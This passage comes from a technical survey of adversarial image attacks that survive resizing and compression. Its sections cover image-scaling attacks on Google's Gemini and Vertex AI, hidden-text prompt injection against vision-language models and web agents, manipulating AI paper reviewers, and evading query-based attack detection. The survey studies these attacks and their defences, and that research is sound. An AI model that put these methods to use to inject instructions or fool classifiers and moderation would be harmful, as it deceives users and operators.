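Quiring and colleagues tested this defence against attackers who knew about it. One attack on area averaging spread its changes evenly over each block, and another changed as few pixels as possible. Both delivered the hidden picture to the classifier every time, but they typically changed the full-size photographs by 95 and 118 levels respectively, largely overwriting them. When the attacker could choose a photograph that already resembled the hidden picture, the changes fell to about 40 and 64 levels. The hidden picture was still visible in all cases.

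Against Pillow, the attack could change two pixels freely for each pixel of the resized image, and all other pixels by at most 10 levels. It failed on all 120 image pairs with bilinear resizing. With bicubic resizing it succeeded on one of 120, and the hidden picture was plainly visible in that one.

Switching to a robust resizer does not completely remove an attack built for a vulnerable one. In the example above, averaging would leave the patch 29 levels too dark, so a faint trace of the hidden picture would remain. Quiring and colleagues found that such traces no longer made the classifier give the attacker's label but sometimes stopped it from giving the correct one. For operators who have to keep a vulnerable resizer, they propose replacing each pixel it reads with the median of nearby pixels it does not read. This restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images and preserved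 it for at least 98.9% of clean ones. The replacement step also took much less time than running the classifier.

This defence held up when the attacker knew about it, which is rare for defences against manipulated images. It held up because resizing, unlike a neural network, is simple enough to analyse completely.

### Attacks on deployed systems

Xiao and colleagues attacked image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. They did not know how the services resized pictures, so they worked out each one's settings from its responses to up to 150 specially made test pictures. They then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The three Chinese services labelled every photograph as a sheep or goat with their highest confidence. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the photographs as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

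Six years later, the same weakness turned up in AI assistants. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions in large pictures so that the text appeared only after the system shrank them. The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on a phone, and on the AI assistant Genspark. In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits had to identify each system's resizer before the attack would work. The company gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the mismatch exists in current products but not how reliably an attacker can use it.

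Zeeshan and Satti (2025) automated the search in *Chameleon*. Their program alters a picture, sends it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the response and revises the alteration, for up to 50 rounds. The abstract reports success in 84.5% of attempts across scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for static attacks, which don't adapt to the model's responses. The comparison is hard to assess because the results section gives different figures, 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two search methods, and no results for static attacks.

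It is also unclear how much of the attack's success comes from resizing. Zeeshan and Satti did not report how the model handled the same pictures without shrinking. The success rate varied only from 86% to 92% across resizing methods, although an attack that exploits skipped pixels should depend heavily on the method. The altered pictures typically differed from the originals by 18 to 22 levels, which is more than a 16/255 budget allows and could mislead a model even without resizing. The tests used one model and 20 pictures.

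### Text that models read only at small sizes

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) included the control missing from *Chameleon*. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a model did not report a hidden instruction in the 512-pixel picture but did report it in a smaller copy. They used an image generator to blend the instruction into busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth. They tuned the generator on pictures that had passed the same test with a different model, then showed 300 new pictures to four commercial models.

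| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The effect is large only for tiny copies and nearly disappears at 224 pixels, the input size of the common version of CLIP. But all the originals measured 512 pixels, so the test doesn't show whether success depends on the final size or on how much the picture shrinks. If the amount of shrinking matters more, a 1,792-pixel original reduced to 224 pixels would be as risky as a 512-pixel one reduced to 64.

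Proper averaging doesn't stop this attack. In a separate test on 100 pictures with another model, area averaging changed the success rate only from 68% to 67%, and JPEG compression at quality 75 followed by averaging gave 69%. This is probably because the letters consist of broad light and dark shapes, which a correct resizer preserves. Shrinking removes the fine texture that kept the model from reading them. Quiring and colleagues' fix works by making hidden content visible, but a model can still overlook visible content. Zhao and colleagues measured only what models reported and don't claim that people would miss the text.

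The effect was small in practice, even for software that acts on instructions. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages used by AI agents, the agents took actions related to the hidden instruction in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline. An image encoder used for search doesn't follow instructions, so the only concern there is that shrinking a picture may change what it appears to contain.

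### Perturbations that stay dormant

Processing can also activate a perturbation while leaving the picture looking the same. In the earlier two-frequency example, the encoder's score is 3 times the low-frequency strength plus 4 times the high-frequency strength. An attacker can set the low frequency to 0.8 and the high frequency to −0.6. On the unprocessed image these contribute +2.4 and −2.4, so the score is 0, the same as for an image with no perturbation. If processing deletes the high frequency, the score rises to 2.4. A perturbation that used only the low frequency would score 3, so hiding the attack until the image is processed makes it a fifth weaker.

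Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, built images meant to fool classifiers only after processing, with a total perturbation budget of 16/255. They first trained a network to produce perturbations that still work after JPEG compression and resizing with randomly chosen settings. They then used 100 steps per image to add a second perturbation that makes the unprocessed image resemble the clean one in the network's internal features, while keeping the processed image adversarial. The first perturbation is mostly low-frequency and the second mostly high-frequency.

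Zou and colleagues tested their images on ordinary classifiers, most of which they had not used to build the images. Before processing, these classifiers labeled 63.0% of the images correctly on average, and classifiers trained to resist attacks labeled 84.3% correctly. After processing, the attack fooled such hardened classifiers up to 96.3% of the time. The unprocessed images also evaded a detector of adversarial images 89.2% of the time, about four times as often as ordinary attacks did.

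Processing helps conceal the attack but doesn't strengthen it. When Zou and colleagues left out the camouflage, the attack succeeded on 92.8% of processed images, averaged over ordinary and hardened classifiers, but only 7.2% of the images kept their correct label before processing. With ten steps of camouflage, the success rate fell to 91.6% and the share with a correct label before processing rose to 37.2%. More steps hid the attack better but lowered the success rate further. The attack fails if a system doesn't compress or resize the image. Success here means any wrong label, not necessarily one the attacker chose.

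Dormant images distort the survival rate because it counts only attacks that succeed on the unprocessed image, which leaves out the images whose camouflage worked. The survival rate could therefore be low even when most of the processed images mislead the encoder. The attack success rate after processing includes dormant images.

### Compression before the attack

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compression itself makes classifiers easier to fool. They compress an image, compute the perturbation on the compressed version, and pass the result to the classifier without compressing the perturbation.

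They also tried the reverse order, using the single-step attack on a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes:

| Order of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack, no compression | 79.26% |
| Attack only | 23.38% |
| JPEG, then attack | 8.46% |
| Attack, then JPEG | 45.86% |

Images uploaded to a website usually match the case in the last row, where compression nearly doubled the classifier's accuracy under attack. For these images, the experiment therefore supports the view that processing weakens attacks that don't account for it.

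The amplification in the third row is uncertain. Elsewhere, Evans and colleagues give the accuracy under the plain attack as 10.03%, which would shrink the gap to less than two points. On the same photographs, the iterative attack was less effective after compression, leaving accuracy at 4.73% instead of 0.01%. Some comparisons may also be uneven, because the default settings they list give the iterative attack a budget of about 5/255 and ten steps on compressed images, but 2/255 and five steps on uncompressed ones.

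Their comparison on six hardened classifiers is better matched because it uses a stated budget of 8/255 throughout. When the images were compressed first, accuracy under the iterative attack fell by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points. Compression alone may account for part of this drop, but they don't report these classifiers' accuracy on compressed images without an attack. In their test on larger photographs, JPEG alone at quality 25 lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points.

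Evans and colleagues attribute the effect to compression discarding detail that supported the correct label, which leaves the image closer to being misclassified. To check this, they altered 100 images in many small ways, compressed every altered version and counted how many kept the correct label. Fewer did at lower quality factors. Because compression came after the alterations, as it would on a website, the result has some bearing on uploads. It suggests that a perturbation that survives heavy compression can be weaker and still cause an error, but not that compression helps a perturbation survive.

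There is also a mathematical argument that compression makes an attack easier, based on a limit to how fast the classifier's scores can change. Such a limit guarantees that sufficiently small perturbations fail, but not that larger ones succeed, so it doesn't prove the claim.

The order that Evans and colleagues study can occur in search when someone perturbs an existing JPEG, saves it losslessly and submits it to a service that doesn't recompress it. Recompressing the file with the same quantisation table would erase most of the small changes.

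### Storing one size and embedding another

A search engine may make one small copy of a picture for its results page and another for its encoder. If the software that makes the first copy averages pixels and the software that makes the second skips them, an attacker can craft a picture that shows a garden on the results page but running shoes to the encoder. Because the stored embedding would come from a real photograph of shoes, it could match a search for running shoes as well as any genuine result, whereas perturbations hardened against JPEG lose much of their similarity to the target.

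Whether this is possible depends on details that operators may not have checked. CLIP's original code is protected because it resizes with Pillow, which smooths images as it shrinks them. The Keras version skips this smoothing by default, so it would be exposed if an indexer fed it large downloads. Shrinking one of img2dataset's averaged 256-pixel copies to 224 pixels reduces it by a factor of 1.14. This is below the bilinear filter's width of 2, so even a bilinear resizer that skips smoothing would read every pixel. An indexer can therefore remove this weakness by making one properly averaged copy and computing the embedding from it. If it also displays that copy, users see nearly the same picture that the encoder receives.

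Processing on other people's websites also gives some protection. Xiao and colleagues note that cropping or blurring before the final resize usually breaks the attack, unless the attacker knows about it and can compensate. A smaller copy made by a publishing system would also break it, because the encoder's resizer would then read different pixels. JPEG compression protects less. Changing one pixel by 150 levels typically changes each of the 64 brightness coefficients by about 19, which is more than half a quantization step for nearly all of them at quality 82. The attack therefore suits someone who controls the file until the search engine downloads it.

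Averaging doesn't stop hidden text of the kind Zhao and colleagues made, so they built a detector that compares the text a model reads in the 512-pixel picture with what it reads in nine smaller copies. The detector rejects a picture if text appears consistently only in the smaller copies. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean pictures. In a smaller test, where the attacker had adapted to the detector, it cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. Reading each picture ten times would take a lot of computation for an index of billions of pictures.

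A completely replaced picture may be easier to detect. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that their methods reliably find attacks that change the whole scaled image, even when the attacker adapts to them. Dormant perturbations need a different check, because the picture looks the same at both sizes. Zou and colleagues' example images passed two existing tests for image-scaling attacks. An indexer could compare the picture's embeddings before and after compression and resizing, since a dormant attack works only if processing changes how the network represents the image.

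## Attacks when the exact settings are unknown

Hardened attacks work well in experiments where the attacker knows how images will be processed, but search engines don't publish their thumbnail sizes, JPEG settings or resizing software. Processing is therefore much more likely to remove most attacks if attackers can't guess or learn these settings.

Attackers rarely do well by ignoring the unknown steps. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur cut the attack's success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model, and from about 73% to below 17% on another. An attacker can do better by covering a range of plausible settings, searching for the right ones, or working them out from the system's answers.

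### Covering a range of settings

The attacker can apply expectation over transformation across every setting the system might plausibly use. Shin and Song's results at a budget of 3/255 show the benefit and the drawback. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack optimised for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
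| No JPEG | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| Quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

An attack prepared for JPEG quality 50 gained nothing from simulating JPEG when the images were compressed at quality 25 instead. Compared with that attack, one prepared for all four settings left the model's accuracy 4 points higher at quality 50 but 35 points lower at quality 25.

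To concentrate on the setting where the attack was doing worst, Shin and Song gave the gradient for each setting *i* the weight

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}$$

where *L* is the classifier's loss, a measure of its error that the attacker wants to raise. If three settings have a loss of 3 and the fourth has a loss of 0.5, the fourth gets a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.68 each.

Not knowing the exact settings is a bigger problem for dormant attacks, because the attacker has to predict what the processing will remove. Zou and colleagues note that any camouflage left after processing can weaken the attack, which is why they train with random settings.

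The closest test to an index-side attack comes from face recognition. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) perturbed 3,000 gallery photographs so that clean photographs of the same 300 people would no longer match them. The attacker knew the encoder but not how the system cropped and resized each face. The team tested crops from seven face detectors and four resizing methods.

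When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. With different detectors, success fell as low as 22%, although many mismatched pairs still exceeded 90%. The resizing method made little difference, except for an attack that used neither blurring nor random transformations. That attack barely moved the embeddings when the attacker computed it with nearest-neighbour resizing. It failed even when the system used the same method, so mismatched resizing can't fully explain the failure.

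Croft and colleagues then averaged each step over nine variants, five with different crops and four with different resizing. In one of the weaker pairings, this raised the success rate of an attack called LowKey from 66% to 90%. When the detectors matched, it weakened the attack, raising the average cosine similarity between the perturbed photograph and its clean original from −0.58 to −0.17, though every attack still succeeded.

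These figures probably overstate the attacker's success. The random crops came from the same set of detectors as the test, so the attacker had in effect a list of candidates that included the right answer. The main tests also reused the crop found on the clean photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on the perturbed photograph, the crop shifted slightly and LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, even with every setting known. The strength of the perturbations is also unclear, because the budgets were 8 or 12 levels but the reported signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels would mean typical changes of 60 levels.

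### A retrieval attack with unknown resolution and pooling

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, tested attacks on image retrieval systems whose exact settings were unknown. Their adversarial image is a query that hides what the user is looking for. Someone who wants to check whether a private photograph is online could submit a picture of a flower that the encoder treats as that photograph. The search would return results for the photograph, but the search operator would see only a flower.

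The optimisation starts from the flower and alters it to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of the private photograph. An optional penalty, weighted by λ, limits the visible change. Tolias and colleagues mostly set λ to zero, because the result stayed much closer to the flower than to the photograph even without the penalty.

Their encoders first turn a picture into a grid of activations, with one channel for each feature the network has learned. A pooling step then reduces each channel to a single number, for example its maximum, its sum or a generalised mean that gives more weight to large values. An attacker who doesn't know the pooling method can minimise one of three losses:

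- the average mismatch over several candidate pooling methods
- the difference between the two full grids of activations, which covers every pooling method
- the difference between the two histograms of activations in each channel, which covers any pooling method that ignores position

Matching the full grids of activations does not keep the photograph private, because traces of it can appear in the flower image and an operator can partly reconstruct it from the activations. The histogram loss avoids this by discarding the activations' positions.

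Not knowing a retrieval system's pooling method was a small obstacle to the attacks that Tolias and colleagues tested. They measured retrieval by mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. On a benchmark of Paris landmarks, an attack built for generalised-mean pooling lost 4.4 points out of 32.9 when the system used sum pooling instead. With any of the three loss functions designed for unknown pooling, the drop was at most 0.8 points across five pooling methods.

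Unknown resolution was harder. For this case, the attacker averages the mismatch over a set *S* of sizes:

$$\min_x\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \ell\big(x^{\hat{s}},\, x_t^{\hat{s}}\big) + \lambda\,\|x - x_c\|^2$$

Here *x* is the adversarial image, *x_c* the flower, *x_t* the private photograph and ℓ any of the mismatch losses. The mark on *s* means that the attacker blurs each picture before shrinking its longer side to *s* pixels. Tolias and colleagues added the blur after noticing that embeddings varied between implementations of bilinear resizing. The perturbation tended to be fine detail, which these implementations handle differently. Blurring stops the optimisation from relying on that detail.

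The test covered four benchmarks, with 70 queries for each of the revised Oxford and Paris landmark collections and 50 each for Holidays and Copydays. The original pictures were 1,024 pixels on the longer side. The table shows how many points lower precision was with the histogram attack than with the private photograph itself when the system shrank queries to sizes the attacker had not optimised for.

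| Benchmark | Precision of the real query at 512 pixels | Loss at 768, no blur | Loss at 768, blur | Loss at 512, no blur | Loss at 512, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 7.4 |
| Paris | 49.7 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| Holidays | 82.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Copydays | 82.1 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 11.3 |

At the original 1,024 pixels, the losses were at most 2.4 points. At 512 pixels, blurring cut the average loss from about 17 points to 9, so most of the attack's effect survived at a size it was not designed for. At 768 pixels, blurring helped less, and on Oxford it increased the loss.

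In tests with another encoder, optimising for several resolutions clearly beat optimising for one. Spacing those resolutions logarithmically improved results at very small sizes but made them worse at larger ones.

The effects of unknown settings can also compound. Many retrieval systems apply whitening, which recentres and rescales the embeddings. In one test, an unexpected image size of 768 pixels lowered the attack's score by 0.8 points alone and unknown whitening lowered it by 0.2, but the two together lowered it by 5.1. A web image goes through more unknown steps than these two, and the test did not include JPEG compression.

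The perturbations were also large. With λ at zero, the reported distortion corresponds to a typical change of about 34 levels per colour value, and the average similarity to the private photograph was 0.990. Raising λ until the typical change fell to about 7 levels reduced the similarity to 0.767. An attack limited to 8/255 would therefore be less able to cover unknown sizes. The attacks needed little computing time. With one encoder, the simplest attack took 3.9 seconds per image, and the histogram attack over many sizes took 40.6 seconds.

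### Searching for the compression setting

An attacker can search for the right setting instead of compromising between many. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) query the target system once per image, then search for the JPEG quality that makes the attack work best. They build on an older attack by Carlini and Wagner that balances success against visible change. The table shows what each addition to that attack contributed when the attacker had access to the target network.

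| Attack | Success at quality 70 | Success at quality 80 | Success at quality 90 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.067 |
| With simulated JPEG at a fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.068 |
| With the search for the best quality | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.121 |

The fixed simulation evidently suited quality 80. At quality 90, it did worse than an attack that ignored JPEG. Shin and Song found the same effect over a much wider range of settings. The search removed this weakness.

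It also raised the distortion by 77%, so stronger perturbations may explain part of the gain at qualities 70 and 90. They can't explain all of it, since the extra distortion brought no improvement at quality 80, which the fixed simulation already matched.

Soares de Souza and colleagues expect their search to need less computation than averaging over several quality settings, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. The method covers only JPEG, and they say that formats such as JPEG2000 need separate treatment.

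### Working out the processing from a system's answers

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, show that an attacker can identify the processing from nothing more than the labels a classifier returns. Their method tests one guess at a time:

1. Find two pictures with different labels. Mix their pixels and keep halving the difference until the pictures differ in one pixel by one level but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
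2. Guess the processing, such as "a central crop to 224 pixels".
3. Change both pictures in ways that the guessed processing would erase. For a crop, this means changing only the margins.
4. Submit the changed pictures. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the changes get through, and at least one of the labels will probably change because both pictures lie so close to the boundary between them.
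5. Repeat with new changes until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is below 1%, or move on to another guess.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify preprocessing settings by querying classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, using ten random models per experiment. Identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70 queries on average, and identifying a crop took 52. Identifying an arbitrary resize to between 200 and 800 pixels took 632 queries, but only 49 when the attacker considered just the common sizes and methods. If there are several preprocessing steps, the attacker can identify the first while treating the rest as part of the classifier, then move on to the next.

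The attacker can then avoid testing changes that the processing would erase. For cropping and resizing, the attacker submits pictures at the classifier's input size, finds a perturbation at that size, and computes the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces it after processing. For JPEG, the attacker compresses each trial picture before submitting it, and so tests only changes that survive compression.

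The table gives the average length of the perturbation needed to have an image classified as a chosen label, for the best of the attacks tested. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Processing | Attack that ignores it | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | not applicable |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 22.2 | 19.6 |
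| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| JPEG at quality 80 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| Shrink to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |

When an attacker knew a single processing step, that step lost most of its protective effect. Attacks that ignored the processing stopped improving after about 10,000 queries per image and never caught up with attacks that accounted for it, so more queries could not replace this knowledge.

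The gains from resizing probably depend on the software, because the resizers in this test skipped most of the original pixels. A resizer that averages every pixel, like the one in CLIP's original code, does not provide those gains.

The last row is closest to an ingestion pipeline and much less favourable to the attacker. Even when the attacker knows the whole chain, the perturbation corresponds to a typical change of about 22 levels per colour value, which is more than a budget of 16/255 allows. But this attacker could see only the network's outputs. Someone attacking a system that runs a public encoder could use queries to identify the processing and then compute the perturbation with exact gradients.

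### From submitted queries to planted images

Someone who plants an image may wait days for the search engine to index it, and can't see the copy that the encoder receives. An attack designed for a range of settings suits this case best because it needs no feedback. The attacker can also narrow the range in advance by reading the quantisation tables in JPEG files from a blog, a delivery network or a results page. These tables show how coarsely the displayed copies were compressed, though the encoder may receive a different copy.

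Attackers can publish the picture on their own website at the encoder's likely input size. It then needs little resizing or cropping, unless the engine makes a thumbnail of another size.

The compression search needs only one answer per image, so the attacker could tolerate a delay of a few days. However, it adjusts only one JPEG setting, while a planted image may go through three rounds of compression with resizing in between. If the image does not appear in the results, the attacker cannot tell which step removed the perturbation or whether the engine has indexed the image.

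Guess-and-check suffers most from delay. Each of the 40 halvings depends on the previous answer, so at three days per answer they would take four months. The attacker could finish in four rounds by publishing 1,023 evenly spaced intermediate pictures at once in each round, which would replace ten halvings, but this would require about 4,000 nearly identical pictures. The answers would also be less reliable than a classifier's labels, because rankings change as the index grows and depend partly on the text around each picture.

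An attacker may be able to learn a search engine's resizing and cropping steps through quick reverse image searches. The engine compares embeddings of submitted and indexed pictures, so it has good reason to process both in the same way. The attacker could then use those steps to prepare an image to plant in the index, but would miss any thumbnail step applied only to indexed pictures. The operator could also notice the probing. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes storing past queries and checking them for sequences that resemble an attack in progress, but it also presents "query blinding", a way to evade this detection.

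Queries are more useful for learning how a pipeline processes images than for finding the perturbation. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested perturbations found through queries alone, using 150 images per attack, and then compressed the results as JPEGs. For Square Attack, which covers the picture with large squares, 15.3% survived, meaning that the model's confidence fell by less than 0.05. Two other query attacks, SimBA and SimBA-DCT, did worse. A perturbation tuned on a reverse image search could also fail if a blog then compressed the image.

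Tolias and colleagues leave attacks through indexed images as an open problem, and none of these experiments planted pictures in a search index with hidden processing. A decisive test would use a public encoder behind an ingestion pipeline whose settings the attackers don't know. Researchers would plant clean pictures, plain attacks, attacks that cover a range of settings and, for comparison, attacks computed with the true settings, then count how often each kind ranked first for its intended queries. If covering a range worked nearly as well as knowing the true settings, keeping them secret would give a search engine little protection. If it worked no better than the plain attack, secrecy would account for most of the protection. The test would also need some pipelines with settings outside the attackers' assumed range, since both Croft and colleagues and Shin and Song tested only settings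 their attacks had covered.

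## What survives real platforms and chains of several steps

Most of the survival rates so far come from experiments in which researchers applied a single step with settings they chose. A social platform applies several steps without publishing its settings, and a picture that moves from one site to another goes through more. Attacks built for one platform have survived its processing well, but they did much worse on other platforms and after a second round of processing.

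### Uploads to Facebook, WeChat and QQ

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* provides direct evidence. A team led from the University of Macau uploaded perturbed photographs to Facebook and the Chinese platforms WeChat and QQ, then downloaded the platforms' copies and tested whether those copies still fooled a classifier. The team had full access to the classifier and counted any wrong label as a success. Because the platforms limit uploads, it tested only 200 images on Facebook, 100 on WeChat and 50 on QQ.

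The table gives the percentage of images that fooled VGG-19, a standard classifier, after upload. Before upload, the plain attacks succeeded on 98–100% of images and the hardened ones on 89–100%. The momentum attack is iterative and carries part of each step's direction into the next. The minimal attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

| Attack | Facebook, plain | Facebook, hardened | WeChat, plain | WeChat, hardened | QQ, plain | QQ, hardened |
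|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 81.5 | 90.5 | 34.0 | 71.0 | 46.0 | 64.0 |
| Iterative | 45.0 | 93.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |
| Momentum | 77.5 | 94.5 | 34.0 | 80.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
| Minimal | 12.0 | 70.0 | 22.0 | 65.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |

Hardening helped in every case. The largest gain on Facebook was with another classifier, Inception-v3, where hardening raised the minimal attack's success rate from 26.5% to 88.0%. Among the plain attacks, the minimal one did worst on Facebook. The team suggests that it leaves images so close to the boundary between two labels that a small disturbance pushes them back across it. The QQ figures are rough, since a rate of 60% from 50 images could easily be off by 14 points either way.

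The platforms' columns can't be compared directly, because the per-pixel limit was 1/255 on Facebook, 2/255 on QQ and 3/255 on WeChat. The minimal attack has no such limit, but it also made larger changes on WeChat and QQ than on Facebook. A separate test used the same plain iterative attack on all three platforms, with a limit of 1/255. It succeeded on 45.0% of images after Facebook, 19.5% after WeChat and 21.0% after QQ.

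Compression explains part of this. The quantisation tables in the downloaded files corresponded most often to quality 92 on Facebook, 85 on QQ and 58 on WeChat. With the standard table, the smallest quantisation step for brightness is 2 at quality 92 and 8 at quality 58, so in flat areas Facebook's rounding preserves some of a random ±1 pattern, while WeChat's removes practically all of it. But QQ did about as much damage as WeChat despite compressing much less, so it probably alters pictures in other ways too.

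The team doesn't report how often the classifier mislabeled unperturbed photographs after an upload, so all these rates may count some errors caused by compression as successes. The uploads probably involved no resizing, because the pictures were small (256 pixels on a side in the set used to model the platforms) and Facebook shrinks only images above 2,048 pixels. The results also date from 2023 or earlier, and platforms may have changed their processing since then.

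### Simulating a platform from its outputs

Outsiders can't compute a gradient through a platform's own code, so the Macau team built a simulator with two parts. The first is an encoder-decoder network, which condenses a picture and then expands it again. It predicts what the platform will change apart from JPEG, such as its enhancement filter, and adds that change to the picture. The second is a differentiable JPEG layer that uses Shin and Song's cubic formula and the quality factor most common on that platform. The team trained the simulator on 3,000 pairs of uploaded and downloaded images, minimising

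$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\|\,P(x_i) - J\big(x_i+\Omega(x_i),\,q\big)\big\|_2$$

where *P* is the platform, *J* the JPEG layer at quality *q*, Ω the network and *M* the number of pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs brought almost no further improvement.

The iterative attacks then raise the classifier's loss on the original and the simulated copy together:

$$\lambda\,L\big(F(x'),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L\big(F(G(x')),y\big)$$

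Here *F* is the classifier, *G* the simulator, *y* the true label and λ a weight between 0 and 1. This is EOT with only two cases, the unprocessed image and the image after the platform's processing. Lower values of λ generally made the attack stronger after the upload but weaker before it.

The simulator did not have to be very accurate for hardening to work. Facebook typically changed colour values by about 5 levels, and the simulator's copies differed from Facebook's by about 3, which is more than the one-level perturbation itself. The simulator was less accurate on WeChat, but hardening still more than tripled the iterative attack's success there.

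Most of the improvement on Facebook came from the simulator's JPEG layer. Against ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the iterative attack succeeded on 43.5% of uploaded images without hardening, 60.5% when hardened with the network alone and 88.5% with the full simulator. Shin and Song's method, which simulates only JPEG, reached 81.5%, though it had succeeded on only 58.0% before upload. The network contributed more on QQ, where the attack on VGG-19 succeeded 60% of the time with the full simulator and 26% with JPEG alone.

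Attacks hardened against a simulator of one platform often fail on another. When the team sent its Facebook attacks to the other platforms, the hardened iterative attack's success rate fell from 93.0% on Facebook to 25.0% on WeChat and 26.0% on QQ, about 5 points better than the plain version. The minimal attack gained more from hardening, 21 points on WeChat and 34.5 on QQ, but still failed more than half the time. An attacker who wants to cover several platforms would need image pairs from each. The team has published more than 10,000 such pairs from the three platforms, so others can train simulators without uploading anything.

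### A second step after a real upload

Someone may save a picture from Facebook and post it on a blog, where a search engine finds it and compresses it again. In the closest test of this, images that had been through Facebook were processed once more before ResNet-50 classified them. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 1/255 and were optimised without the second processing step.

JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the plain iterative attack's success rate from 43.5% to 19.5%, and the hardened attack's from 88.5% to 39.5%. The hardened attack still succeeded about twice as often as the plain one, but both rates fell to about 45% of their previous level, so hardening the attack against Facebook's processing had not made it better at withstanding the second compression. Random resizing and padding had a similar effect, cutting the plain attack's success rate to 23.5% and the hardened attack's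 to 41.5%.

The test did not include the second step alone. Quality 75 is much coarser than Facebook's usual 92, so it might have done nearly as much damage to images that had never been uploaded. The missing baseline for clean images also matters. Feature Distillation, the modified JPEG compression described earlier, raised the plain minimal attack's apparent success from 19.0% to 34.5%, most likely because the defence itself caused the classifier to make mistakes.

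### How losses combine in simulated chains

More recent work covers other tasks but mostly simulates the processing. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, 2026) altered figures in scientific papers so that AI models would review the papers more favourably. Each review scores eight aspects from 1 to 10, and the team summed the changes. The standard iterative attack raised the total by 12.19 points on average across three models. Resizing the figures reduced this to 10.84, JPEG compression to 9.97, and resizing followed by JPEG to 8.91.

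The two losses combined as if they were independent. Resizing alone preserved 89% of the effect and JPEG alone preserved 82%. The chain preserved 73%, the product of the two. Two other attacks also kept about 73%. Losses won't combine this way in every chain. In the retrieval tests by Tolias and colleagues, an unexpected image size and unknown whitening together caused a far larger loss than the sum of their separate losses.

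Zhao, Khan and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget, the JPEG quality or the amount of resizing, so it is hard to tell how demanding the reviewer test was. The average also doesn't show how the loss was distributed. A fall of 27% could mean that every attack weakened slightly or that about a quarter of them stopped working.

An adversarial image can also pass through a chain of processing steps with no measurable loss of effect. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) protects photographs by making commercial image editors mistake them for prohibited content and refuse to edit them. The team optimised each perturbation for 5,000 steps at 16/255 against a group of public encoders and moderation models. At each step, it applied a crop, resizing, blur, JPEG compression or a flip, chosen at random. Editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI refused to edit more than 88% of the protected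 images.

The team then simulated a screenshot by resizing the image's longer side to 1,080 pixels, blurring it slightly and saving it as a JPEG at quality 75. Refusals did not fall, but the test photographs measured at most 1,024 pixels on a side, so the resizing enlarged them slightly and removed little detail. In separate tests, neither halving their size nor saving them as JPEGs at quality 50 reduced refusals.

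The worst result came from a simulated social-media preview, which combined a square crop around the subject with contrast adjustment and sharpening. OpenAI's editor had refused nearly every protected image before this processing, but refused about 72% afterwards. The optimisation included random crops but not contrast adjustment or sharpening, which may explain the drop. These tests used 48 photographs, so each photograph accounts for about two percentage points.

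Optimising for more than one image size helped, as it did in the tests by Tolias and colleagues. Nasery and colleagues first optimised only on copies shrunk to the public encoders' input size. When they added crops at full resolution, the refusal rate of xAI's editor rose from 17% to 75% at a budget of 8/255.

### When compression changes the task itself

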